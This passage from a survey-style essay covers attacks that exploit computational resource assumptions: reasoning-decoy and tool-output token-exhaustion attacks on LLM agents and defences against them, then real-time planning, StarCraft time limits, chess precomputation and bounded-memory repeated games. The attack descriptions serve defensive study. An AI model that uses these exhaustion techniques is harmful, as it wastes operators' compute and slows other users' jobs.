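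A tool can also waste tokens by returning too much text. An agent usually sends the model the whole history of the task at every step, so a long result uses tokens each time. If a 10,000-token result arrives at the first of 20 steps, the model reads it again in each of the 19 remaining steps, which adds 190,000 input tokens. The history may also fill the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of padding as one of three ways to exhaust an agent's resources, along with oversized tool outputs, which also draw long replies from the model, and repeated error messages that keep the agent retrying.

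There is less evidence from deployed agents. *Clawdrain* (2026), a paper on attacks through third-party skills for OpenClaw agents, describes it as limited.

### Filtering the input

Kumar and colleagues tested whether decoys could be filtered out before the model reads the page. Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious instructions caught none of them, since a laborious puzzle breaks no safety rule. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to keep only the text relevant to the user's question. With tailored decoys, this brought the reasoning back to its normal length but cut accuracy from 60% to 30%, or to 40% according to another passage of the same paper. With general decoys, the model still reasoned six times as long and got every answer wrong. Its answers dealt only with the decoy, so the filter had presumably kept the puzzle and removed the story.

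Paraphrasing the page worked better. With tailored decoys, the reasoning was 1.5 times its normal length and accuracy was 40%. With general decoys, the reasoning was half its normal length and accuracy was 50%.

These accuracy figures are very rough. All of them are multiples of ten, which suggests a test of about ten questions, and accuracy without any defence supposedly rose from 60% to 100% when the researchers added a decoy. The researchers measured the defences only on pages that contained decoys, so the results don't show how much accuracy an operator would lose by filtering or paraphrasing pages without them.

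### Limiting the number of tokens

A token budget limits the damage from any of these attacks, but it also limits legitimate reasoning. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026), five models averaged between 1,500 and 2,700 tokens on non-adversarial questions that required deliberate reasoning, such as graduate-level science. A limit of 2,500 tokens would cut off many of these answers but still let an attacker waste more than 2,000 tokens on a question that normally needs 160. A model that reaches the limit while working on a decoy may never get to the user's question, and the operator then pays for an empty answer.

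Such a limit could reduce accuracy on hard but legitimate problems. Zhang and colleagues note that the loss depends on the size of the budget, but neither they nor the researchers behind the attacks above measured it. This is a serious gap, because a budget is the easiest defence to install.

Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, since the attacker doesn't control it. Text from an untrusted page could then no longer make the task count as harder. They didn't test the idea, and the budget might be too small when a short question requires a lot of reasoning about a long document.

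Zhou and colleagues tried limiting total tokens and the number of calls to defend against the tool-calling attack. The limits capped how much the attack could consume, but it still worked on most models and used up much of the allowance.

Chen and colleagues propose a stricter system for agents. A trusted program divides the job into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each a single token allowance, based on what benign runs have needed. Before every call to the model, it checks that the remaining allowance covers the most tokens the call could use. Retrying doesn't renew the allowance, and all attempts at recovery draw on one shared reserve that nobody can refill. The trusted program also verifies that each subtask is complete instead of relying on the agent's report.

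Chen and colleagues report that this keeps total consumption within bounds while legitimate tasks still succeed. But the operator has to know the subtasks in advance and be able to check each one reliably, which is realistic for processing customer orders but much less so for open-ended research. An attacker can still stop a subtask from finishing by wasting the allowance.

### Detecting runaway reasoning

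Early stopping could preserve more legitimate reasoning than a fixed budget if a program can tell early which responses will run too long. Han and colleagues found that the first 32 tokens of a robot's response gave a useful warning. A score based on those tokens had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation probably overstates the score's value, because they compared only the responses to texts with the highest and lowest scores. They suggest switching to a short answer or a smaller model when the warning appears, but they didn't test this.

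Zhang and colleagues look for warning signs in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Their detector, RADAR, tracks how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output. It also measures how similar the shares of attention given to the same words are in both places. If the prompt and the output contain the same two words, and these receive 60% and 40% of the attention within the prompt but 20% and 80% within the output, the similarity is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences, or 1 − ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.6.

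In one model, the average similarity was 0.81 for direct answers, 0.71 for useful reflection, 0.39 for responses stuck in a loop, and 0.12 for those that kept reconsidering a settled answer. The pattern isn't universal, since looping responses from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, averaged 0.75. RADAR combines the attention measurements with the response's length so far. It classified responses into these four types with 89.8% accuracy and usually detected trouble well before the repetition began. In one group of attacks, it reached 50% confidence after about 450 tokens, while the repetition started after about 4,450.

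When RADAR detects a problem, it shifts the model's attention back towards the normal pattern. Across five models, this reduced the share of attacked responses that ended in a loop from 37% to 27%, so most attacks that had worked before still worked. Accuracy on tasks without an attack fell by 0.8 points in one model and rose in the other four.

A blunter method stops the model from repeating any sequence of three tokens. On the one model where Zhang and colleagues compared defences, this reduced looping from 56% to zero but lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 66.4% to 58.4%. RADAR reduced looping to 40% and kept accuracy at 65.6%. AUSteer, an existing method that adjusts selected parts of the model's internal activity, did slightly better than RADAR on both measures, reducing looping to 37.3% with no loss of accuracy.

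Zhang and colleagues tested RADAR on attacks that make a model repeat itself or reconsider a finished answer, but not on the decoys from *OverThink*. A model working through a decoy makes progress on a real problem, so its attention may look much like that of normal reasoning. RADAR also needs access to the model's attention weights, which the company running the model has but an operator who rents it over the internet usually doesn't.

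## What happens when the world moves while the planner is thinking?

A slow answer does harm only if something changes before it arrives, and most planners are built on the assumption that nothing will. In chess, the position stays the same while a player thinks. Classical planning, the branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, treats the starting state as fixed until the plan is ready. The Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, also leaves out the time spent choosing, since the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

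*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes synchronous environments from real-time ones. A synchronous environment waits for the agent's action *a*, then computes the next state from the current state *s* as *T*(*s*, *a*). A real-time environment updates at a fixed interval whether or not the agent has answered, and treats a missing answer as an empty action. If the environment updates every 2 seconds and the agent thinks for 9, four updates pass without an action. The agent's choice takes effect at the fifth, but it was based on a state that is by then four updates old.

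If the interval is longer than the agent ever needs, the two environments behave identically. A designer can therefore rely on the assumption for years without noticing it.

### How an opponent can use the delay

Suppose a guard robot has to choose which of two doors to block. It spends 0.2 seconds considering each way the intruders could split up between the doors. With one intruder there are two possibilities, so the guard decides in 0.4 seconds. Walking from one door to the other takes four seconds, so the guard can easily keep up.

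Then four companions arrive. Five intruders can divide themselves in 32 ways, and the guard now needs 6.4 seconds to think. Before the guard finishes, one intruder walks to the unguarded door and gets through. The other four only need to stand there, because their presence makes the situation slower to analyse, much as a decoy does to a language model.

The intruders compute less than the guard, and the guard could have stopped them with a crude rule, such as following any intruder who walks towards the other door. So the example meets both conditions for an attack on a resource assumption. But a feint would easily fool that rule, which is presumably why the designer wanted a planner.

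Another fix is to let the guard finish its plan and then check that the situation is still the one it analysed. But if any change makes the guard start again, an intruder can keep it from ever acting by taking a step every few seconds. The check therefore has to cover only the facts the plan depends on, and the designer has to know which facts those are.

### Plans that expire during planning

Suppose a train leaves in 10 minutes. One route to the station takes 4 minutes to work out and 7 minutes to travel, so the traveller arrives a minute late and misses the train. Another takes 2 minutes to work out and 7.5 to travel, so the traveller arrives with half a minute to spare. A planner that ignores its own thinking time chooses the first route because the travel time is shorter.

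*An Approach to Temporal Planning and Scheduling* (Gerevini, Saetti and Serina, 2011) describes a planner that handles outside events at known times by restricting certain actions to time windows. Even with the timetable, such a planner can miss a train if its clock starts only when the plan is finished.

In situated temporal planning, which Cashmore and colleagues introduced, the clock starts when planning starts. The planner usually has several partial plans to choose from. The amount of work left on each is unknown, and the deadlines may be too, because they depend on actions the planner hasn't chosen yet.

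*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) describes how Shperberg and colleagues approached this. They treat each partial plan as a process that competes for processor time, and give it two probability distributions. One is for the computing time that the process still needs, and the other is for its deadline. The planner repeatedly decides which process gets the next unit of time, a form of metareasoning. If one process gets the processor to itself, its chance of success is

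Σ P(it needs exactly *t* minutes) × P(its deadline is no earlier than *t*),

summed over all values of *t*.

In the paper's example, a plan to take the train needs exactly eight more minutes of planning, while a plan to take a taxi needs four or eight with equal probability. Suppose the train plan must start within eight minutes and the taxi plan within six. If the planner divides its time equally, both plans fail, because the taxi plan has had only three minutes of work by its deadline and the train plan only four. Working only on the taxi plan succeeds half the time, while working only on the train plan always succeeds.

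A robot's actions also take an uncertain amount of time to carry out. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) gives an example where the deadline is five time steps and every action takes either one step or ten, with equal probability. An outline with one action can meet the deadline at most 50% of the time, and an outline with two actions in sequence at most 25%. The planner estimates planning and execution times from past experience.

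These planners were built for deadlines that may be uncertain but don't react to the planner. An opponent who sets the deadlines does react, and records of past runs without that opponent are a poor guide to what the opponent will do. In the train example, suppose that once it is too late for the planner to switch plans, an opponent can move either the train's deadline from eight minutes to seven or the taxi's from six to three. Always choosing the train, which is the best plan when chance sets the deadlines, now always fails.

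The planner does better by choosing at random. If it picks the train a third of the time and the taxi otherwise, it succeeds in a third of cases whichever deadline the opponent moves, and no other mixture guarantees more. This guarantee holds only if the opponent can't see which plan the planner is working on.

### The frame limit in StarCraft

StarCraft is a real-time strategy game in which both players build armies and fight at the same time. AIIDE, a conference on AI in games, holds an annual contest for StarCraft programs. Under its *Tournament Rules* (2025), a program should spend no more than 42 milliseconds on each frame, the smallest step of game time. That is about the length of one frame, since the rules equate an hour of play with 86,400 frames, or 24 per second.

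A program loses the game if any of these things happens:

- one frame takes more than 10 seconds;
- ten frames take more than 1 second each;
- 320 frames take more than 55 milliseconds each.

The last limit is the strictest for a program that is slightly too slow. It allows 320 slow frames, about 13 seconds of play, in a game that can last an hour.

The game waits for a slow program only within a single frame, and the penalty exists because these waits hold up the game. A program that needs three seconds to plan an attack has to spread the work over about 70 frames, while the opponent's units keep moving. It can't pause the game to think, because pausing counts as a loss.

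An opponent could try to push a program over the time limit. Suppose a program compares every pair of units on the map in each frame. With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs, and with 200 units there are 19,900. If comparing 4,950 pairs takes 15 milliseconds, comparing 19,900 takes about 60. An opponent who builds 100 extra cheap units could win on time after 13 seconds, without winning a battle. The contest publishes every entry's source code afterwards, so an opponent can look for such weaknesses in programs that return the next year.

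A loss on time is not by itself evidence of such an attack, because the penalty is the same whether the program's own code or the opponent's army made it slow. A simple fix for the pair-counting program is to check a quarter of the pairs in each frame. This brings the time back to 15 milliseconds, but some of the program's information will be a sixth of a second old.

### Preparing moves before the clock starts

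In chess with a clock, the position stays the same while a player thinks, but the player's remaining time shrinks. Replies prepared before the game take almost none of that time. With an hour for 40 moves, a player has an average of 90 seconds per move, but one who plays the first 15 from memory has about 144 seconds for each of the other 25.

*Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* (Orton, 2021) proposes a mathematical model of this advantage. Each player has an ordinary method of choosing moves, such as running the chess program Stockfish for one second, and a much stronger method that is too slow to use during the game, such as running Stockfish for an hour. Before the game, the player selects a set of positions and stores the stronger method's move for each. During the game, the player answers instantly in any stored position and uses the ordinary method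 elsewhere. Each stored position carries a small penalty, λ, because memory is limited.

The prepared player needs stored moves only until the game reaches a position that the ordinary method can win. One line of moves is enough if the opponent always plays the same way, because the game then always reaches the same winning position. When the opponent varies its play, the game can reach many such positions, and the player needs a line for each.

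Orton measures this variety by the entropy *H* of the positions where the prepared player first gains the advantage. *H* is zero if there is only one such position and ln *n* if there are *n* equally likely ones. Let *L* be the greatest possible number of moves in a game, *v* the value of the advantage and *P* the probability that the stronger method reaches it. For any ε between 0 and 1, a store of at most

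*L*(1 − ε)e^(*H*/ε)

positions is enough to score at least (1 − ε)*vP*. With *L* = 200 and ε = ½, the limit is 100 positions against a completely predictable opponent and 6,400 against one whose games lead to eight equally likely positions. The formula overstates the work in the second case, since eight lines of 200 moves contain at most 1,600 positions. But it gives a definite sense in which a predictable player is easy to prepare for.

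A second theorem gives the minimum variety a successful player must have when both sides can prepare. This minimum rises as memory becomes less of a constraint, but it can be very low. With 200-move games and the λ of 0.00001 that Orton used in his experiment, a player whose equilibrium score is 50% needs less variety than two equally likely positions would provide. The theorem shows some randomness is necessary, but it gives little guidance on how much a real chess program should use.

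The experiment matched a Stockfish that had 10 milliseconds per move against an identical program with moves prepared at 50 milliseconds per position. Orton made the unprepared program choose randomly between its two best moves, with a setting *r* that controlled how often it picked the weaker one. If the second-best move scores 20 hundredths of a pawn lower, the program chooses it about 12% of the time at *r* = 10 and 45% at *r* = 100.

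Preparation worked best against programs that nearly always played their best move. As *r* rose, preparation became less effective and required more stored positions. At about *r* = 100, the harm from playing weaker moves began to outweigh the benefit of being unpredictable. At that setting, the program chooses a move that is a whole pawn worse 27% of the time. White gained more from preparation than Black did. Orton attributes this partly to the advantage White already has, and partly to Black having to store more variations to prepare to the same depth, because Black moves second.

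Preparing moves before the game is a borderline case of an attack on a resource assumption. The victim assumes that the opponent has to find moves during the game, but a prepared opponent already has moves stored and computes less than the victim during play. The victim can correct this weakness by randomising its play, which takes almost no extra computation but loses some playing strength.

But the stored moves are good only because someone searched longer for them. Searching 10,000 positions for 50 milliseconds each takes more than eight minutes, while a player who makes 100 moves at 10 milliseconds each computes for one second. Nobody can guess thousands of strong chess moves the way anyone could have guessed the distant stone of 1997, so preparation is closer to out-computing the opponent ahead of time.

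### Language models in games that don't wait

Language-model agents often think for so long that the delay matters even without an opponent. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, timed nine models on standard planning problems, in which nothing changes while the model plans. The models dated from June 2024 to February 2025 and took between 14 and 160 seconds on average to write a plan, or about 340 to 3,800 StarCraft frames. These figures are out of date and include delays from busy servers, but they show how much the early reasoning models depended on the world staying still while they planned.

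In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents in three simple games that continue while the agent thinks. In Freeway, the agent crosses a road with moving cars. In Snake, it collects apples that disappear after a while. In Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner that follows a script. The game advances each time the model produces a certain number of tokens. If the agent has no action ready, it keeps moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

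They compared a slow reasoning model, a fast model that answers at every step, and AgileThinker, which runs both together. The table gives the average score across the three games, calculated from their results, with 1 as the best score observed. The first three rows are for games of medium difficulty and the last three are for hard ones.

| Agent | 32,000 tokens per step | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
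|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, slow | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3, fast | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| AgileThinker with both | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, slow | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fast | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| AgileThinker with V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

The slow model's score fell from the best to almost zero when only the pace of the game changed. In one game of Snake, it correctly predicted that taking the nearest apple would lead to a collision, but the position it was analysing was two steps out of date.

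In AgileThinker, a slow model reasons continuously while a fast model chooses an action near the end of each step. The fast model sees the latest position and can read the slow model's unfinished reasoning, so it doesn't have to wait for a complete plan. The method requires running two models at once and some tuning. With 8,000 tokens per step, the best allowance for the fast model was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games.

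With V3.2 on the hard games at 4,000 tokens per step, the fast model alone scored slightly better than AgileThinker, which combines it with a slow model. When the game moves quickly enough, the slow model's unfinished reasoning may be of little use, and reading it takes time.

Telling a model to think less didn't solve the problem. When its thinking budget equaled the length of a step, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.93 in Freeway with 32,000-token steps but 0.09 with 8,000-token steps, and it often exceeded its budget.

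Even the fastest of these games was slow by ordinary standards. On DeepSeek's own service, a token took about 0.047 seconds, so 4,000 tokens took about three minutes and 32,000 took about 25 minutes. Wen and colleagues repeated the test in real time with six minutes per step. The slow model scored 0.12 in Freeway, 0.04 in Snake and 0 in Overcooked, while AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89. Newer hardware shortens these times, but a rival who moves every few seconds would still make many moves before such a planner finished thinking.

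### Training an agent to act in time

Schneider and colleagues tried to remove the assumption by training. They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on Frogger, another road-crossing game, and on Snake. One copy learned in games that waited for its answers, and another in games that kept moving. The third had a fixed limit on its reasoning, so it always acted before the next update. They tested all three on a new Frogger task, in which the frog has to cross the road and return. The table shows the percentage of games won.

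| Training | 400 tokens per update | 200 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that waited | 49.2 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fixed reasoning limit | 97.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Games that kept moving | 94.6 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 69.3 |

All of the first copy's losses came from failing to act in time, and they rose from 50.8% of games at the slowest pace to 100% at the fastest. The copy with a fixed limit never lost that way, but it made bad moves in up to 76% of games because it had too little time to reason. All three copies began as the same model and went through the same number of training steps, so the comparison comes close to showing the effect of correcting the assumption while holding computation constant. It is the clearest evidence that the assumption, rather than weak reasoning, can cause losses.

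The successful training ran the games in real time, added new observations to the model's context while it was still reasoning, and gradually increased the pace from a slow start. On the Snake tasks used in training, at 50 tokens per update, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 with real-time games alone, to 0.60 when new observations were also added, and to 0.85 when the pace also increased gradually. On a Snake task that the model hadn't trained on, the final score was only 0.60.

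Even the best copy failed to act in time in 19% of the fastest Frogger games. The method also needs a simulator whose speed the trainer can control, which isn't possible in the physical world. Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model in two simple games, and the cars in Frogger didn't react to the frog. This kind of training teaches an agent how quickly its usual surroundings change, but an opponent could change them faster.

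### Thinking only when stuck

A design that uses less computation has a fast model make every decision and calls a slow one only when something seems wrong. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested this in the shooting game Doom. The fast model made a decision every half second. When its confidence was low or it had stopped making progress, a larger model used the screen image to write a plan while the game continued.

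In the versions where the agent committed to its plans, the plans started from an image typically 9 to 29 seconds old. The agent didn't reach the exit in any of the 33 games. With a simple rule to explore whenever it was stuck, the agent covered as much of the map as it did with the larger model's plans, but it died more often, 2.7 times per game against 1.3. With only three games per version, the difference in deaths could be chance.

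The delay was probably not the main reason for these failures. The larger model often decided that an ordinary door was locked and went looking for a key, a mistake it could also have made with the game paused. Bailo didn't vary the speed of the game, so the experiment can't show how much the delay contributed.

Pausing the game is the most direct way to keep the world from moving while the planner thinks. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), pausing improved the results of a model called Luna on tasks that required real-time interaction. On 100 real-time tasks at the highest difficulty, another model, Astra, passed 9% at very high reasoning effort and 8% at low effort. The extra reasoning raised the average time per attempt from 4.3 to 7.2 minutes and the cost from $2.76 to $4.50. One of the paper's authors, new to the games, passed five times as many tasks in less than a third of the time. This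 comparison includes only one person, but the gap is large.

Most tests of agents still pause the world while the agent thinks. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) warns that such a test could rank a slow, careful agent above a fast one that would do better in practice. A buyer who relied on that ranking would choose the agent that is easier to attack.

*Realtime-Bench* (2026), like Wen and colleagues, measures time in tokens instead of seconds so that results don't depend on the speed of the hardware. But a token count would not register the delay from an attack that slows the hardware itself, as the long chains of tool calls did when they halved the speed of other users' jobs.

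None of the games described here had an opponent who deliberately exploited the agent's thinking time. The closest case may be a fighting game that Kang and colleagues used in 2025. *System1-Arena* (2026) reports that they improved performance in that game and in a trading simulation by matching the model's size and numerical precision to the time available. A smaller model reasons less well, but in a fight it can respond before the opponent's next attack.

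## What can a player with more memory do to a player with less?

A player who meets the same opponent many times can gain by remembering what the opponent did. That memory is limited, so an agent's designer has to guess how much of the past will matter. Game theorists study the effects of limited memory in repeated games, in which two players play the same simple game repeatedly and see each other's move after every round. A player's score is usually the average over all rounds.

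Even a small game has an enormous number of strategies when it is repeated many times. Neyman remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Most of these strategies depend on details of the past that no real player could track. Theorists therefore often consider only strategies that need limited memory, and they limit it in two main ways.

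One way to limit a player's memory is to model the player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the player's move, and the opponent's move then determines the next state. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states.

The other limit is bounded recall, which lets a player use only the last *k* rounds. If each player has two moves, there are 4^*k* possible records of *k* rounds, so an automaton with 4^*k* states can carry out any such strategy. The reverse doesn't hold. "Cooperate until the opponent has defected twice, then defect forever" takes only three states, but no fixed recall is enough for it, because the player may forget the first defection before the second comes. Ben-Porath (1991) notes in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* that an automaton has some flexibility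 about what information to retain.

Both limits apply only to carrying out a strategy, not to finding it. Ben-Porath suggests imagining players of unlimited ability who must act through limited devices.

### Copying a known machine

The effect of extra memory is easiest to see in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The seeker wins a point from the hider if the coins match and loses a point to the hider if they differ. A player who tosses a fair coin every round breaks even on average against any opponent.

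Suppose the hider is an automaton with *n* states, and the seeker knows its design. The seeker can build a copy, start it in the same state and show the same side of the coin as the copy does. The coins then match in every round, so the hider never wins, and the copy doesn't need the hider's rules for what to do after a win.

The seeker here needs no more memory than the hider. The hider's designer assumed that a pattern of *n* states was too complicated to predict, but the seeker could predict it because it knew the design.

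A seeker that knows only how many states its opponent has can still win, but it needs far more memory. It can list every possible machine of that size and play perfectly against the first one. If it loses, that guess was wrong, and it moves on to the next. There are *n*^(2*n*+1) × 2^*n* machines with *n* states, or about 10^24 when *n* is 10, and the seeker needs states for each.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, found a method that needs far fewer states. His seeker can keep winning by tracking only what the hider does while losing, and a hider with *n* states can do this in at most 2^(*n*+1) × *n* different ways. For ten states that is 20,480. However, because the seeker ignores the rest of the hider's design, it loses track of the hider's state after a wrong guess. Makarov's seeker therefore contains many copies of each losing behaviour, arranged in a ring,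 and he proves that some random order of the copies beats every *n*-state hider in all but finitely many rounds. Against ten-state hiders, his seeker needs at most about 900 million states, compared with about 10^25 for the full list.

Whatever method the seeker uses, its size must roughly double for each state the hider gains. A hider with *n* states can repeat any pattern of *n* coins, and about 2^*n*/*n* of these patterns differ in more than their starting point. To win every round from some point on, the seeker must cycle through a loop of states that produces the same pattern. Each pattern needs a separate loop of at least *n* states, so the seeker needs about 2^*n* states in total.

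### Hiding among many machines

The hider can use this arithmetic as a defence. Before the game, it tosses a coin *n* times and builds a machine that cycles through the results in order, whatever the seeker does. The seeker may know that the hider did this, but doesn't know the results.

Consider a seeker with *m* states. Its moves during each pass through the loop depend only on its state at the start of that pass and on the coins it sees. For any one starting state, the coins are as unpredictable as fresh tosses, so the probability that the seeker wins at least a share ½ + ε of the *n* rounds is at most e^(−2ε²*n*). The probability that this happens for at least one of the *m* starting states is therefore at most *m* · e^(−2ε²*n*).

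With *n* = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the probability for one starting state is about two in a billion. A seeker with a million states, a thousand times as many as the hider, therefore has at most a 0.2% chance of ever winning 60% of a pass. With *n* = 100, the same formula gives 14% for a single starting state, which is too high to give a useful bound against a seeker of any reasonable size.

Ben-Porath used this idea to prove a theorem about all zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. His paper appeared in a journal in 1993. Let *V* be the value of a single round, the average score that the first player can guarantee by choosing moves at random in the best proportions. Let *V*(*n*, *m*) be the value of the repeated game when the players choose, possibly at random, among automata with *n* and *m* states. If *Q*(*n*) ≥ *n* and

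ln *Q*(*n*) / *n* → 0 as *n* → ∞,

then *V*(*n*, *Q*(*n*)) → *V*. A machine with *n*^10 states satisfies the condition, so in the limit it gains nothing from its size. A machine with 2^*n* states doesn't, because ln 2^*n* / *n* stays at 0.69.

A similar counting argument works outside zero-sum games. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium (2010)* constructs a mixture of machines and shows that an automaton that fools two of them must use different states for each, so its number of states limits how many it can fool.

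In matching pennies, the larger machine (the seeker) gains an almost total advantage over an *n*-state opponent when it has about 2^*n* states. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) showed that this advantage does not jump suddenly at that point. When *n* is large, a seeker with 2.001^*n* states wins almost every round, and one with 1.999^*n* does nearly as well. The paper left open how well a seeker with far fewer states, such as 1.5^*n*, can predict its opponent.

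An exponentially larger seeker can still need very little memory. A computer with *b* bits of memory has 2^*b* states, so a seeker with 2^1000 states needs only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is just enough to write down one pass of the hider's loop. A real hider would need about the same storage for its list of tosses, which the automaton model counts as states. An ordinary computer can therefore easily beat a program that relies on a short secret loop.

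Choosing moves at random during the game is a better defence. Neyman points out that an automaton with one state can play a random move every round, which makes the two-player zero-sum theory trivial. But such a player ignores everything its opponent does, so in matching pennies it only breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always shows heads.

### Players who see only recent rounds

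In 1988, Lehrer proved a counterpart of Ben-Porath's theorem for players with bounded recall. If one player recalls the last *n* rounds and the other recalls the last *Q*(*n*), the longer recall gives no advantage in the limit under the same condition, ln *Q*(*n*) / *n* → 0.

Neyman's proof shows how a player with little recall can follow a very long plan. The player prepares a long random sequence of moves. In most such sequences, no run of *n* consecutive moves appears twice, so the player can use the last *n* moves to work out where it is in the sequence and which move comes next.

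For example, a player who recalls 40 rounds might try to play a random loop of 100,000 coin tosses. The loop contains about five billion pairs of places where the same 40 tosses might appear, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^40. The chance that any 40-toss sequence repeats within the loop is therefore below 0.5%. An opponent who recalls 1,000 rounds, 25 times as many, still remembers too little of the loop to see it repeat.

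Even perfect memory doesn't help in a game that ends before the loop repeats. Neyman proves that an opponent with unlimited memory gains nothing in the limit if the game lasts at most e^(*Kn*) rounds, for some constant *K* that depends on the game. *The strategic value of recall* (Peretz, 2012) later gave an explicit formula for the value in terms of the single-round game, its number of repetitions and the players' recall.

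These guarantees weaken when several opponents act together. Neyman gives a three-player game in which two players can hold the third to 5 points a round by randomising independently, or to 4 by coordinating so that they sometimes both choose their first move and sometimes both choose their second. The third player would normally notice a shared pattern and respond to it, but cannot if the pattern is too long to remember. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* shows that the amount of this coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the punishers' recall to the victim's. A victim can therefore limit the damage by remembering more, but the memory it needs grows with that of its opponents.

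### Filling a player's memory on purpose

An opponent can also make a player use up its memory. The clearest examples come from the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. As in Oesterheld's version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

With unlimited memory, both players defect throughout. Defecting in the last round is safe because the other player can't retaliate afterwards. Since both will defect then whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

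The first step of that argument is to count the states a player needs to defect only in the last round. Against tit-for-tat in a game of *T* rounds, the best plan is to cooperate *T* − 1 times and then defect, which earns one point more than cooperating throughout. While an automaton follows this plan, its opponent cooperates in every round. If the automaton has fewer than *T* states, it must enter some state twice by the last round. From then on it repeats the same cooperative moves and never defects.

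Such a machine could defect earlier, but it would lose more points than it gained. Defecting in the last two rounds earns 4 + 1 = 5 points instead of 6. Therefore, as long as both players have at least two states and fewer than *T*, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing only its own machine.

Cooperation can survive even when the machines are large enough to count all *T* rounds. In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Neyman showed that for any whole number *k*, if *T* is large enough and both machines have between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which both players score within 1/*k* of full cooperation. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended this kind of result in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality* (1994). Neyman's later, more general version limits only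 the smaller machine, whose number of states must grow more slowly than any exponential in *T*.

The equilibrium works by requiring a pattern so complicated that following it uses up the states a player would need for counting rounds. Suppose a player has 1,000 states and the game lasts 100 rounds. The partner opens with a four-move signal chosen at random from 16. The signal determines which mostly cooperative 60-move pattern the two must then repeat, and any departure brings punishment.

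The player needs 15 states to read the signal and another 960 to follow all 16 patterns, since it has to be ready for each. That leaves 25 of its 1,000 states. Defecting only in the last round after one chosen signal would take 36 more, because the player would have to tell the second pass through that signal's pattern from the first. It could make room by leaving out another pattern, but it would then gain only one extra point after the chosen signal and be punished for most of the game whenever the omitted pattern's signal came up. The player also sends signals of its own, which fill the partner's memory in the same way.

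The burden here benefits both players because it protects their cooperation. A hostile opponent could use the same method to crowd out whatever it didn't want a player to track, much as a long tool result can crowd a language model's context window. Adding memory helps the player only up to a point, because the opponent can make the required pattern longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, more memory can also lower both players' scores. Neyman notes that once every machine's size is exponential in *T*, with a large enough constant, the equilibrium scores are the same as for unlimited players, so both get 1 point a round instead of nearly 3.

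*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that a pattern designed to exhaust a machine fails when there is noise. If one move in the opening signal goes wrong, the two players follow different patterns, and each mistakes the other for a defector.

The results also depend on counting memory in states. An automaton needs 1,000 states to count 1,000 rounds, but an ordinary program needs only a ten-bit counter. *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines* gives the example of the rule "defect if the opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated". No finite automaton can carry out this rule in an endless game, although a programmer could write it in a few lines. Filling a real program's memory would take far more data than these examples suggest, unless its designer had set a very small limit.

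### Planning against a forgetful robot

The theorems establish whether a strategy exists, but an attacker also has to find one. In *Memoryless Adversaries in Imperfect Information Games* (2023), Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu studied how to compute a winning strategy against a player with little or no memory.

In one example, an old restocking robot in a warehouse follows directional markers on the floor. It can't see moving obstacles and chooses its direction based only on the marker in front of it. A new robot has to reach a shelf without a collision. The new robot knows where the old one is, what it can observe and what its goal is, but not which way it turns at each marker.

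A forgetful player reveals its rules as it plays. If the old robot turns left at one blue marker, the new robot can predict that it will turn left at every blue marker. The new robot could list all the rule sets that fit what it has seen and plan for every one of them, but the running time of that calculation can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

Raju and colleagues avoid the list by first working out a limit on how many rounds the new robot needs to force a winning loop, if it can win at all. They then write the contest as one logical formula, of the form "there is a move for the new robot such that, for every move of the old one, there is a move...", with one alternation per round. A standard solver finds the new robot's moves, which form a decision tree. In one small warehouse, the new robot moves beside a corridor and waits one turn. It then takes one route if the old robot comes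 back and the other if it doesn't.

This method puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the input size, though the time may grow exponentially. A matching lower bound implies that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

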